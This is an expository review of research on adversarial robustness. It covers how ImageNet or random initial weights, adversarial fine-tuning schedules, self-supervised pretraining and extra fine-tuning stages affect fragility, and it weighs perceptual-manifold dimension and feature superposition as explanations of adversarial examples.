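Researchers have also kept the task data fixed and changed the weights that a network starts from. They found that a pretrained backbone can make a model fragile even when the task data would not. On a dataset of letters, a network trained from random weights kept 99.69% accuracy when AutoAttack could make only tiny changes to the input, while one that started from ImageNet weights kept 0.00%. On photographs the difference is much smaller, because networks trained from scratch also fail once the attack is strong enough.

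### ImageNet weights or random weights

In *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 networks on seven datasets, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet. Six of the datasets contain photographs. The researchers made the seventh, Alphabet, by shifting the 26 English letters and adding random noise, with 1,000 training images per letter. They used no adversarial attacks when training on the seven datasets.

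In this table, the number before each slash is the accuracy of the network trained from scratch, and the number after it is the accuracy of the fine-tuned network.

| Dataset | No attack | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62 / 89.78 | 40.23 / 15.70 | 5.61 / 1.04 | 5.45 / 0.00 |
| NICO | 81.29 / 94.27 | 53.45 / 28.33 | 13.06 / 5.57 | 3.89 / 0.08 |
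| Flowers | 61.29 / 91.98 | 55.96 / 27.86 | 3.48 / 11.35 | 39.31 / 0.24 |
| Cars | 74.54 / 81.25 | 53.61 / 18.57 | 3.46 / 2.46 | 6.90 / 0.00 |
| Food | 74.52 / 78.93 | 28.24 / 22.30 | 2.45 / 0.20 | 0.61 / 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44 / 95.54 | 57.33 / 1.34 | 18.61 / 0.41 | 1.14 / 0.00 |
| Alphabet | 100.00 / 99.94 | 99.92 / 2.90 | 99.69 / 0.00 | 95.73 / 0.00 |

Zhang and colleagues give the budgets as 0.5 and 2.0, without a unit. The numbers are almost certainly in steps out of 255, because a budget of 2.0 would exceed the range if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, use the same shorthand and state the unit. The smaller budget is therefore 0.5/255, one sixteenth of the usual 8/255.

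Pretraining looks harmful when judged by PGD at that small budget. On Pets, pretraining raised clean accuracy by 29 percentage points but cut accuracy under attack from 40.23% to 15.70%. On CIFAR-10, it hardly changed clean accuracy but cut accuracy under attack from 57.33% to 1.34%.

The PGD figures make the networks trained from scratch look more robust than they are. On Flowers, such a network kept 39.31% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 but only 3.48% under AutoAttack at 0.5/255. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so the true accuracy at 2/255 is at most 3.48%. PGD must have missed most of the adversarial examples, perhaps because the network was overconfident.

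Under AutoAttack, the networks trained from scratch led by less than eight points on Pets, NICO, Cars and Food, and trailed on Flowers. Their lead on CIFAR-10 was larger but nearly disappeared at 2/255. A weak pretrained backbone therefore explains little of photo classifiers' fragility at the usual perturbation budgets, since networks trained from scratch fail there too.

On Alphabet, by contrast, ordinary training from random weights produced a robust network, so neither the data nor ordinary training made fragility unavoidable. Using the ImageNet weights instead, with the same data, produced a network that failed on every image under AutoAttack.

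### How fragility passes from the backbone to the new model

To find out how the backbone had this effect, Zhang and colleagues used universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single pattern v that, when added to almost any image x, makes a network f predict a chosen class t, so that f(x + v) = t. An ordinary attack computes a new change for each image, but a universal perturbation has to rely on something that the network responds to whatever the image.

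The fine-tuned Alphabet network's pattern for the letter A looked like noise to a person, but the network classified the pattern by itself as an A with 100% confidence. The corresponding pattern for the network trained from scratch contained visible edges of an A.

The researchers then tried each finished pattern on versions of the same network from earlier in training. The fine-tuned network's pattern worked even on versions from the first batches, when the network could have learned very little from the letters. This suggests that the weakness was already in the ImageNet weights.

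Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test on the photo datasets. They computed universal perturbations on the ImageNet backbone before any fine-tuning, then added them to the images of each task. The perturbations sharply lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but hardly affected networks trained from scratch on the same data. An attacker can exploit this if the backbone is public, as Ban and Dong study in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*.

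The test shows that fine-tuning leaves many of the backbone's weaknesses in place, but not how the backbone acquired them. The backbone could have learned non-robust features from the ImageNet photographs, or it could have bugs of its own, and fine-tuning would preserve either kind of weakness. Testing perturbations from a second ImageNet network with different random starting weights would help distinguish between these explanations.

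A model seems to inherit more fragility when its backbone is poorly suited to the task. Zhang and colleagues measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet by comparing the backbone's features for the two sets of images. Fine-tuned models generally lost a larger share of their accuracy under attack when the dataset was farther from ImageNet. This result rests on only seven datasets, and the two with the largest losses, CIFAR-10 and Alphabet, differ from the others in many ways. The team also found that backbones with little capacity, or ones pretrained on a harder task, generally led to less robust models.

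Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole network left models less vulnerable to PGD attacks than freezing the backbone and training only the head. On Pets, accuracy under PGD was 15.70% after full fine-tuning and 3.38% with the backbone frozen. Full fine-tuning also gave higher accuracy under PGD on the other six datasets.

### Adversarial training on top of a standard backbone

Fine-tuning might repair a backbone more thoroughly if it used adversarial training. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* with ViT-B and Swin-B, two transformers that process an image as a set of patches. For each network, they downloaded two backbones pretrained on ImageNet, a standard one and a robust one that had been adversarially trained at 4/255. They then adversarially trained every model on the new task at 8/255 and tested it with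 ten-step PGD at the same budget.

| Weights trained on the task | CIFAR-10, standard backbone | CIFAR-10, robust backbone | Caltech256, standard backbone | Caltech256, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, ViT-B | 50.45% | 51.62% | 25.91% | 36.68% |
| All, Swin-B | 51.79% | 59.12% | 34.77% | 49.13% |
| Head only, ViT-B | 0.21% | 35.81% | 0.50% | 48.22% |
| Head only, Swin-B | 1.62% | 37.30% | 0.60% | 54.47% |

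Adversarially training only the head did not help with a standard backbone, as expected when the frozen features are fragile. Methods that update a few more weights, such as by training small modules inserted into each layer, did better but still stayed below 20% on Caltech256.

Updating all the weights almost closed the gap for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, but not on Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects. One reason may be that CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while Hua and colleagues trained on only 57 per class from Caltech256. With so few images, a model may have to get most of its robustness from pretraining. That would fit the sample-size theorem, which suggests that a good backbone can make up for a small dataset. However, the two datasets also differ in resolution and number of classes.

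A larger pretraining dataset did not substitute for robust pretraining in these experiments. Hua and colleagues repeated the test with a CLIP version of ViT, pretrained on about two billion captioned images from the web. After adversarial training of all its weights, it reached 45.26% on CIFAR-10 and 5.29% on Caltech256, lower than the standard ImageNet backbone on both datasets. The next group of experiments suggests that the training procedure was partly responsible.

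### Robustness that fine-tuning erases

Ordinary fine-tuning can also destroy a backbone's robustness. When Hua and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the robust Swin-B on Caltech256 without adversarial examples, it reached 87.89% clean accuracy but only 0.16% under PGD. When they froze the backbone and trained only the head, again without adversarial examples, it kept 47.10% accuracy under PGD and lost less than three points of clean accuracy.

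Together with Zhang and colleagues' results, this suggests that fragile features from pretraining often survive ordinary fine-tuning, but robust ones may not, possibly because ordinary training does not require the model to keep features that resist attack. Fine-tuning a robust backbone in the usual way may therefore produce a fragile model. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) still describes keeping pretrained models robust during fine-tuning as an open challenge.

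The inherited robustness also depends on the perturbation size used in pretraining. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breeds, an adversarially trained head on the frozen robust backbone scored 73.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255, the size used in pretraining. This was the highest score of any fine-tuning method that started from a randomly initialised head. At 8/255 it fell to 30.9%, below the 36.3% scored by a model with small trainable modules in each layer. The Stanford Dogs results may overstate how well the backbone's robustness transfers, because the dataset takes its images from ImageNet.

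Fine-tuning loses some robustness because the new head starts with random weights, so early updates can distort good features before the head has learned to use them. Hua and colleagues therefore trained the head adversarially on the frozen backbone before training the whole network adversarially. For full fine-tuning on five datasets, this raised average robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.3% to 57.0%. The backbone and task data were the same, so the gain came from the order of training.

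Zhao and Bagchi found that a robust backbone also makes adversarial training more reliable. Training from scratch against the one-step fast gradient sign method often leads to a collapse in which the network resists that attack but loses nearly all its robustness to PGD. This happened to a ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch with a perturbation budget of 8/255. When they fine-tuned a robust Swin-B on Caltech256 with the same budget, one-step training did not collapse, and its robust accuracy was within 0.3 points of the accuracy from training against PGD.

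### Raising the budget gradually

Robust backbones are scarce because adversarial pretraining takes a lot of compute and most public models have had only standard training. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) investigated why adversarial fine-tuning from standard backbones goes wrong. They fine-tuned six standard backbones on five small datasets of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and everyday objects.

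With a fixed budget, the models often failed to learn the task. A Swin network trained at 4/255 to tell 100 types of aircraft apart reached only 7.70% accuracy on unattacked images. Models tended to end up worse the later their accuracy began to rise. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose from the first epoch, or pass through the data. In the 50-epoch runs with attacks at 4/255, it began to rise around epoch 10 on the everyday objects, around epoch 25 on the cars and after epoch 30 on the aircraft.

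Ngnawé and colleagues think that strong attacks at the start distort the features the task needs. Their remedy is to fine-tune without attacks first and then increase the budget. In epoch t, they train with a budget of α(t)·ε, where ε is the final budget and

α(t) = 0 if t < T₁,

α(t) = (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁) if T₁ ≤ t < T₂,

α(t) = 1 if t ≥ T₂.

They set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. For a final budget of 8/255, training uses no attack until epoch 12. The budget then rises to 3.2/255 in epoch 22 and stays at the full 8/255 from epoch 37.

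These are some of their results at 4/255, with accuracy on clean images before the slash and accuracy under a ten-step, improved PGD attack after it.

| Standard backbone and task | Fixed budget | Gradually raised budget |
|---|---|---|
| Swin, aircraft | 7.70% / 4.80% | 73.80% / 32.00% |
| Swin, everyday objects | 79.97% / 57.16% | 85.43% / 56.39% |
| ResNet-50, dogs | 57.05% / 19.80% | 69.11% / 15.94% |
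| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | 2.80% / 1.60% | 90.90% / 74.10% |

The schedule improved clean accuracy for all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, at both 4/255 and 8/255. According to the paper's results tables, robust accuracy rose in 21 of the combinations at 4/255 and 27 at 8/255. The schedule helped most when fixed-budget training had failed outright.

The attack budget has to increase gradually. When training switched directly from no attack to the full budget, accuracy dropped sharply and usually did not recover. Raising the budget steadily from the first epoch to the last worked almost as well as the full schedule.

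The CLIP backbone was apparently a much better starting point than its poor performance in Hua and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments suggested. Ngnawé and colleagues also got a poor result from a CLIP version of ViT on Caltech256 with a fixed budget of 8/255, at 7.29% accuracy under attack. With the schedule, it reached 33.70%, compared with 26.89% for the ImageNet version. Hua and colleagues had measured 36.68% for the robust ViT, under a slightly different attack and without a schedule.

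Robust backbones usually kept an advantage. With a fixed budget, a robust ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, reached 62.00% accuracy under attack on aircraft at 4/255, while the standard version reached 38.00% with the schedule. But on cars, the CLIP version reached 74.10%, compared with 68.40% for the robust ConvNeXt. Robust pretraining is therefore not always necessary, although we can't tell what made up for its absence because the CLIP model was pretrained on different data. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a benchmark of 1,440 training configurations, also found that robust backbones were often not the best choice. The main comparisons by Ngnawé and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

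### When a fragile backbone makes the model more robust

A standard pretrained backbone can be a better starting point than random weights, even when it is worse than a robust backbone. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained six networks adversarially on ImageNet at 4/255, starting each from random weights or from a standard model of the same design. The standard models had been trained on the same ImageNet images, so pretraining added no new data in this comparison.

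Starting from the standard model raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack in every case. The gain was smallest for a small ConvNeXt, from 37.1% to 41.6%, and largest for a small ViT with convolutional layers at its input, from 34.4% to 44.3%. Clean accuracy also rose by 4.9 to 8.4 points. Starting from standard models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset gave no further benefit.

This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that ImageNet weights usually made models more fragile, but the training that followed was different. Zhang and colleagues continued with ordinary training, which kept the backbone's fragile features, whereas Singh and colleagues used adversarial training on 1.28 million images. That was enough to change those features while still benefiting from what the standard model had learned about the classes.

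Singh and colleagues suggest that starting from a standard model helps because adversarial training is a difficult optimisation problem, and a network that already classifies well gets through the early stages more easily. In their experiments, a ConvNeXt failed to learn when trained from random weights with heavy augmentation, which strongly distorts and mixes the training images. The same training worked when it started from a standard model.

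The pretrained networks had already been through a full round of ordinary training, so they received more training in total than the networks they were compared with. Some of the gain may come from that extra training rather than from the pretrained features themselves. Singh and colleagues later extended adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs, which added another 2.0 to 5.7 points.

### The same pretraining images with and without labels

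Backbones with the same architecture and training images can also differ in how they were trained. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels with seven trained on the same 1.28 million images by self-supervised methods. These methods all train a network to compute similar features for different views of the same picture. The study averaged accuracy over a range of attacks, including universal perturbations.

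On ImageNet, the label-trained network kept 34.5% accuracy under attack. Of the seven self-supervised networks, four did better, with MoCoV3 the best at 40.5%, and three did slightly worse. After linear probing on other image datasets, all seven did better than the label-trained network. MoCoV3 kept 40.3% accuracy, compared with 31.2% for the label-trained network.

Robustness varied more among the self-supervised networks than it typically did between networks trained with and without labels. The first version of MoCo lost 71% of its ImageNet accuracy under attack, the second 52% and the third 46%. The researchers attribute most of the improvement from the first version to the second to a small extra network used during pretraining. The effect of architecture depended on the pretraining method. DINO produced more robust networks with a large vision transformer than with a ResNet-50, while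 the reverse was true for the third version of MoCo.

These comparisons come close to changing only the training objective, but the self-supervised methods also distort the training images in different ways and typically train for longer. Using fewer kinds of distortion in one method, BYOL, made the networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations. Longer training had little effect on attacks computed for individual images, though it gave some protection against universal ones.

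Fine-tuning mostly erased the backbones' differences in vulnerability to attacks on individual images, and their ranking on ImageNet had a correlation of only 0.12 with their ranking on the new tasks. For universal perturbations, the correlation was 0.88. The second result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that patterns made on the backbone still work after fine-tuning. Together, the two results suggest that changing the task training can correct some inherited weaknesses much more easily than others.

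The study also measured whether an attack disturbed the head or the backbone more. It compared how far the attack turned the direction of the model's output scores with how far it turned the direction of the backbone's features. After linear probing, models whose scores turned much more than their features lost more accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the scores of the SwAV network turned 3.1 times as much as its features, and it lost 79% of its accuracy. After fine-tuning, the ratio was 1.7 and it lost 17%. This measurement used only a one-step attack, under which the label-trained network lost the least accuracy of all eight after linear probing on CIFAR-10. The ranking of backbones therefore depends partly on the attack.

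The benefit of self-supervised pretraining largely disappeared in segmentation, where a model assigns every pixel to an object or the background. With frozen backbones on the Pascal VOC photographs, the label-trained model lost 78% of its score under attack and the others lost 73% to 76%. The researchers concluded that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation layers built on the backbone. Alternatively, the attacks may have been too strong to reveal differences, since every model's final score was between 16.5 and 20.5 out of 100.

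Results for detection, where a model finds and outlines objects, were mixed. On a pedestrian dataset, with frozen backbones, the label-trained model scored higher under attack than three of the self-supervised models and lower than the other four. On COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes, it was the least robust, losing 67% of its score, while the best self-supervised model lost 50%. So a more robust backbone may help with one task but make little difference to another.

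### An extra round of training for language models

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) changed the weights of pretrained language models before training them on the final task. They fine-tuned one copy directly on 600 examples of the final task, such as detecting gender bias in text. Before fine-tuning another copy on that task, they trained it on 12,000 examples of a related one, such as detecting political bias or hate speech.

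The attacks replaced words with near-synonyms until the model's answer changed. A pixel budget can't apply to text, so the changes are limited by checks on similarity of meaning. The table gives the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack succeeded, averaged over the three tasks. It also gives the share of individual training sequences in which the extra stage made attacks more successful.

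| Model | Parameters | Attack success, direct fine-tuning | Attack success, with extra stage | Sequences with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 46.5% | 53.0% | 91.7% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 49.2% | 50.8% | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 41.5% | 49.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 40.6% | 44.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 43.9% | 48.8% | 83.3% |
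| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 40.5% | 45.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 762 million | 44.2% | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 49.5% | 52.1% | 75.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | 55.9% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 50.0% | 48.8% | 41.7% |

The extra stage usually made the models easier to attack, even when it improved their accuracy. GPT-2's accuracy on gender bias rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, but the attack success rate also rose, from 39.7% to 47.8%.

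Turbal and colleagues concluded that larger models resist this effect better. The averages mostly support this for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 up to the large version, but results on individual tasks vary a lot. The study's largest relative increase was in RoBERTa-large, where attack success on political bias rose from 35.5% to 47.4%.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of size from that of the training method. For the three models with more than a billion parameters, the researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The smaller increases for these models could therefore come from the frozen weights rather than from size. Even the largest model is small by current standards, and the experiment doesn't show how robust any of the models would have been without pretraining.

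## Measurements inside trained networks

Experiments on data and backbones show which ones make a network more or less fragile, but not what goes wrong inside the trained network. Two recent accounts attribute this fragility to how networks represent their inputs, whichever backbone they use. In one, a network assigns each class to far too many images, most of which look like noise, so every image is close to one that the network would confidently classify as a cat, for example. In the other, a network stores more features than it can keep separate, and attackers exploit the resulting interference. Measurements fit both accounts, but most of the causal evidence comes from toy models.

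### What a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied what they call a class's perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to the class. For a class c and images with D values, it is

PM(c) = { x in [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. For "cat", this set includes many photographs of cats, but also every other image, however meaningless, that scores above 90%.

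Nobody can list all these images, so the researchers sampled them. They started from an image of random noise, changed it step by step to raise the cat probability, kept the pixel values within the legal range, and stopped once the probability passed 0.9. The procedure is much like PGD without a perturbation budget.

They then estimated the dimension of the samples, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the images vary. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their principal directions:

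(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k. If one direction has nine times the variance of a second and the rest have none, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because the second direction has only a tenth of the total variance.

| Network | Values per image | Dimension of a class's perceptual manifold | Dimension of natural photographs |
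|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, trained on CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, trained on captioned images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

As a check, the researchers compared each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the median ratio of the two distances is 2^(1/d), which is 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.0014 for d = 500. This method gave about 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs. For the network's manifold it gave only a lower bound of 500, because a reliable estimate in so many dimensions would take an impractical number of samples.

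CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues used the similarity between an image and a text prompt instead of a probability. They required a similarity of at least 0.6, although real photographs typically score about 0.3 for a vague prompt such as "an image of a cat". The prompt "a photo of a bedroom" and a meaningless string of letters gave manifolds of almost the same dimension, and the samples for both looked like noise.

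Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the researchers call the gap between networks and people exponential misalignment. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the figures for people cover only photographs from the datasets. People would also recognise drawings and grainy pictures of cats, and including these would raise the human figure, though probably to nowhere near 3,060.

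The three networks learned from different images, two with class labels and one with captions, so a defect in one dataset or one backbone can't explain the shared result. However, none of them had adversarial training.

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a manifold with so many dimensions fills most of the image space and therefore lies close to every image. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the perceptual manifold is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

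(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's half-axes.

The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each, the image and the ellipsoid's centre differ by a random amount whose square averages 1/6, and moving within the ellipsoid can't reduce that difference. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, but the ellipsoid extends about R towards it.

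For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072, and the researchers drew the half-axes evenly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. With d = 20, the second term is zero and the squared distance is about 509, nearly the same as between two random images (512). The squared distance falls to 262 for d = 1,500 and to about 13 for d = 3,060. The researchers' simulations gave about 50 for an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives too low a value in that case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and ignores its narrow directions.

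Even the distance in the toy model is much too large for an imperceptible attack. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image by a squared distance of only 3.0. A squared distance of 50 requires a root-mean-square change of about 33/255 per value, four times as much.

The formula also shows that distance depends on the manifold's size as well as its dimension, so a high dimension makes attacks easy only if the manifold is also large. If we keep d = 3,060 but shrink the ellipsoid until R = 1, the squared distance rises from 13 to about 468. The participation ratio does not change when all the samples shrink equally, so it cannot be used to detect this difference.

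### Eighteen networks compared

The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional manifolds that lie farther from a typical image. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard, and found both trends. As the dimension rose, the squared distance from random noise to the manifold fell from about 600 to almost zero. Distances from natural photographs were slightly shorter, but the networks fell in a similar order. Robust ImageNet networks also had lower-dimensional manifolds.

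Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for photographs, and most of their samples still looked like noise. The recognisable samples came from the classes with the lowest dimensions. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, these were horse, dog and deer, whose manifolds had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

The theorems on high-dimensional data concern the number of input values or the distribution of the images, but the dimension of a perceptual manifold can change with training. A defence could therefore try to lower that dimension, though the two trends do not establish that this would make a network robust.

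One difficulty is that the measured dimension depends on how far the sampling method moves each random starting image. If a tiny change is enough for the network to classify noise as a cat with high confidence, each sample remains almost identical to its starting image. Random images vary equally in all 3,072 directions, so the samples do too. A fragile network would therefore get a high measured dimension whatever the overall shape of its manifold.

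The confidence threshold may also affect the comparison. Ordinary networks often give at least 95% probability to the right class on CIFAR-10 test images, while robust networks give 60–70%. A threshold of 0.9 therefore picks out a more extreme set of images in a robust network, which could lower the measured dimension or increase the distance. The researchers also left out models with masked gradients because sampling them would have taken too much computation.

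A correlation across networks can count against a causal claim, but it can't show which property causes the other or whether a third factor causes both. Adversarial training might make a network robust by lowering the dimension. It might equally make the network robust in some other way, and the measured dimension would then fall because noise would no longer be close to an input the network confidently classifies as "cat". The 18 networks differ in architecture, training data and training method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these.

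The same data rule out a strong version of the hypothesis, in which even partial robustness requires a low dimension. One network classified 43.21% of attacked images correctly although its manifolds had very high dimensions, with participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A low dimension could still be necessary for high robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues propose. Researchers could test for a causal effect by penalising high dimension during otherwise ordinary training and then measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

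### More features than neurons

The other account starts with the limited number of neurons in each layer. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, treat the activity of a layer as a sum of feature directions,

h = a₁f₁ + … + a_k f_k + b,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i in the current input, fᵢ is its direction and b is a constant. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a strong feature then produces a false reading of strength aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ) for feature j. Researchers call this arrangement superposition and the false readings interference.

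Superposition works well on ordinary inputs if most features are absent most of the time. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. If a photograph contains two of them at full strength, they add 0.2 to the cat reading, which a small negative bias can cancel. An attacker who raises all 50 features by 0.1 adds 0.5, more than that bias can cancel. As in the linear classifier, the small changes add up because they all push the same way.

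To test whether superposition causes fragility, Gorton and Lewis used a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Thirty copies of the model were trained on data of varying sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero. Overlapping directions would interfere constantly if every feature were always present, so the model does better without superposition in that case. When features are usually absent, interference is rare, and the model can use superposition to represent more features than it has hidden units.

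Each attack changed an input by 10% of the average input length, and Gorton and Lewis measured how much this increased the reconstruction error. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped at one point, where the models had arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, training toy models adversarially on a mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In one pair they compared closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the adversarially trained one. Many adversarially trained models were also more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the pattern of overlaps seems to matter as well as the amount.

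The first experiment tells us more about cause, but it changed more than superposition. Sparsity is a property of the data, so the models were also attacked on different inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect, because inputs with fewer active features give an attack fewer paths through the network. The second experiment kept the data's sparsity fixed, but it shows only that adversarial training lowers superposition. Something other than the lower superposition may have made the models robust.

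The data therefore still contribute to fragility in this account, although they need not be biased. Most objects are absent from most photographs, so even an unbiased sample would encourage superposition. Network size matters too, since a toy model with 100 hidden units could give every feature its own direction. But Ding and colleagues found that making an adversarially trained network much wider improved its robust accuracy only modestly. A shortage of hidden units can explain this result only if wider networks use the extra units to represent more features.

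Correlations in the data also affect which features overlap, according to Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their toy network has to name the class with the most evidence in its input, but it must first compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. If w_j and w_k are the directions that the network uses to score classes j and k, the best small change for turning a j into a k is proportional to

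Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input. PGD attacks closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0. This isn't strong evidence for superposition in particular, because the formula gives the best direction in any linear network, with or without overlapping features.

Stevinson and colleagues' result on attack transfer is more informative. The success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the feature arrangements of separately trained toy networks became more similar. Networks trained on similar data tend to develop similar arrangements, so attacks could transfer between them without a shared backbone. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for fragility.

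### Indirect evidence from image networks

Stevinson and colleagues point out that some superposition is unavoidable in ordinary classifiers. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet scores 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, so the class directions can't all be at right angles. But a ResNet-18 has ample room for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and ordinary training still leaves it fragile. Superposition could explain this only if other features overlap, or if training leaves much of the room unused. Stevinson and colleagues report that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, can cause networks to leave room unused.

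In a real network, the features are unknown, so nobody can count them or set the amount of superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. They expected a layer with more superposition to be harder to reconstruct. They compared four ImageNet ResNet-18s, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with different ℓ2 budgets. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately.

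This agrees with the toy model, but the reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another reason why robust networks would be easier to reconstruct, but adversarial training may remove faint patterns from the layer's activity. That would leave less to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also reports that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several of the usual tests. A good score therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

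Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary features were active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the one-step fast gradient sign method. An attack that exploits interference should activate many features, which fits the PGD result, but the autoencoders may also use more features to represent any unfamiliar activity.

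Superposition could also explain the experiment with apparently mislabelled images. On this reading, the attack activates useful features through interference, and a new network learns from them. The evidence from real networks doesn't rule out a large role for other causes. Gorton and Lewis accept that they can't say how much superposition contributes until someone finds a way to change it in a real network.

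### Are neurons too orderly for superposition?

Researchers originally proposed superposition to explain neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In late 2026, several teams reported that most neurons are much easier to understand than that one.

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. Roughly 90% of the halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presented the argument as a working hypothesis and noted that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

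*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to a language model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model had one dominant role, although some combined unrelated roles.

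These findings don't directly contradict the superposition account of fragility, because that account concerns overlap between feature directions, not how many features each neuron responds to. Shi and colleagues explain that neurons can respond to several features even without superposition. Two features at right angles do not interfere, but if neither direction lines up with a single neuron, each neuron responds to both.

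Conversely, neurons that each have a single function can still interfere through their outputs to other layers. In a transformer, neurons write their output into the residual stream, a shared channel that usually has fewer dimensions than a single layer has neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in this channel but not in the neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue that even perfectly separated features would interfere when they pass through the residual stream.

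The neuron studies also provide little evidence about attacks, because they mostly describe how models process ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations therefore matter little on typical text, but an attacker chooses an input that makes many weak effects add up. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) called for similar tests on gibberish and malicious prompts.

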